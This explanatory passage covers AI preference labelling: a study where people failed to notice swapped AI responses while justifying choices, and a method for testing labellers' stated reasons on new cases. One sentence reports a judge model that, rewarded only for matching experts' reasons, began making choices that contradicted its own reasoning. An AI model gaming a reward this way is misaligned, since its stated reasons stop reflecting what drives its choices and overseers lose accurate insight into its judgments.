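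People can also explain their own choices wrongly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then justify their choice. On some trials, the justification page secretly swapped in the response they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of the swaps. One participant picked a sound explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in response, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

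Some justifications matched the original choice, so people hadn't always forgotten why they made it. They also couldn't see the two responses together while writing, and showing them both might help. But a reason written after a choice is still a guess about what caused it, so developers need to test it.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge model only for matching the experts' reasons, it began to make choices that contradicted its own reasoning. Combining that reward with one for making the right choice worked because the judge then had to get both right.

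Developers can test a human labeller's stated reason on a new case where that reason implies a particular answer. Suppose the labeller says the office worker should get the cautious answer because he has no medical training. That reason implies he should also get a cautious answer when he asks about hay fever tablets. Developers can ask the labeller about that case a few days later, without showing the earlier explanation. If the labeller picks the frank answer, lack of training can't be the whole reason, and severity probably matters too. The labeller might also decide, after seeing the conflict, that the new choice was the mistake. Either way, developers should keep the final reason together with the cases used to test it.
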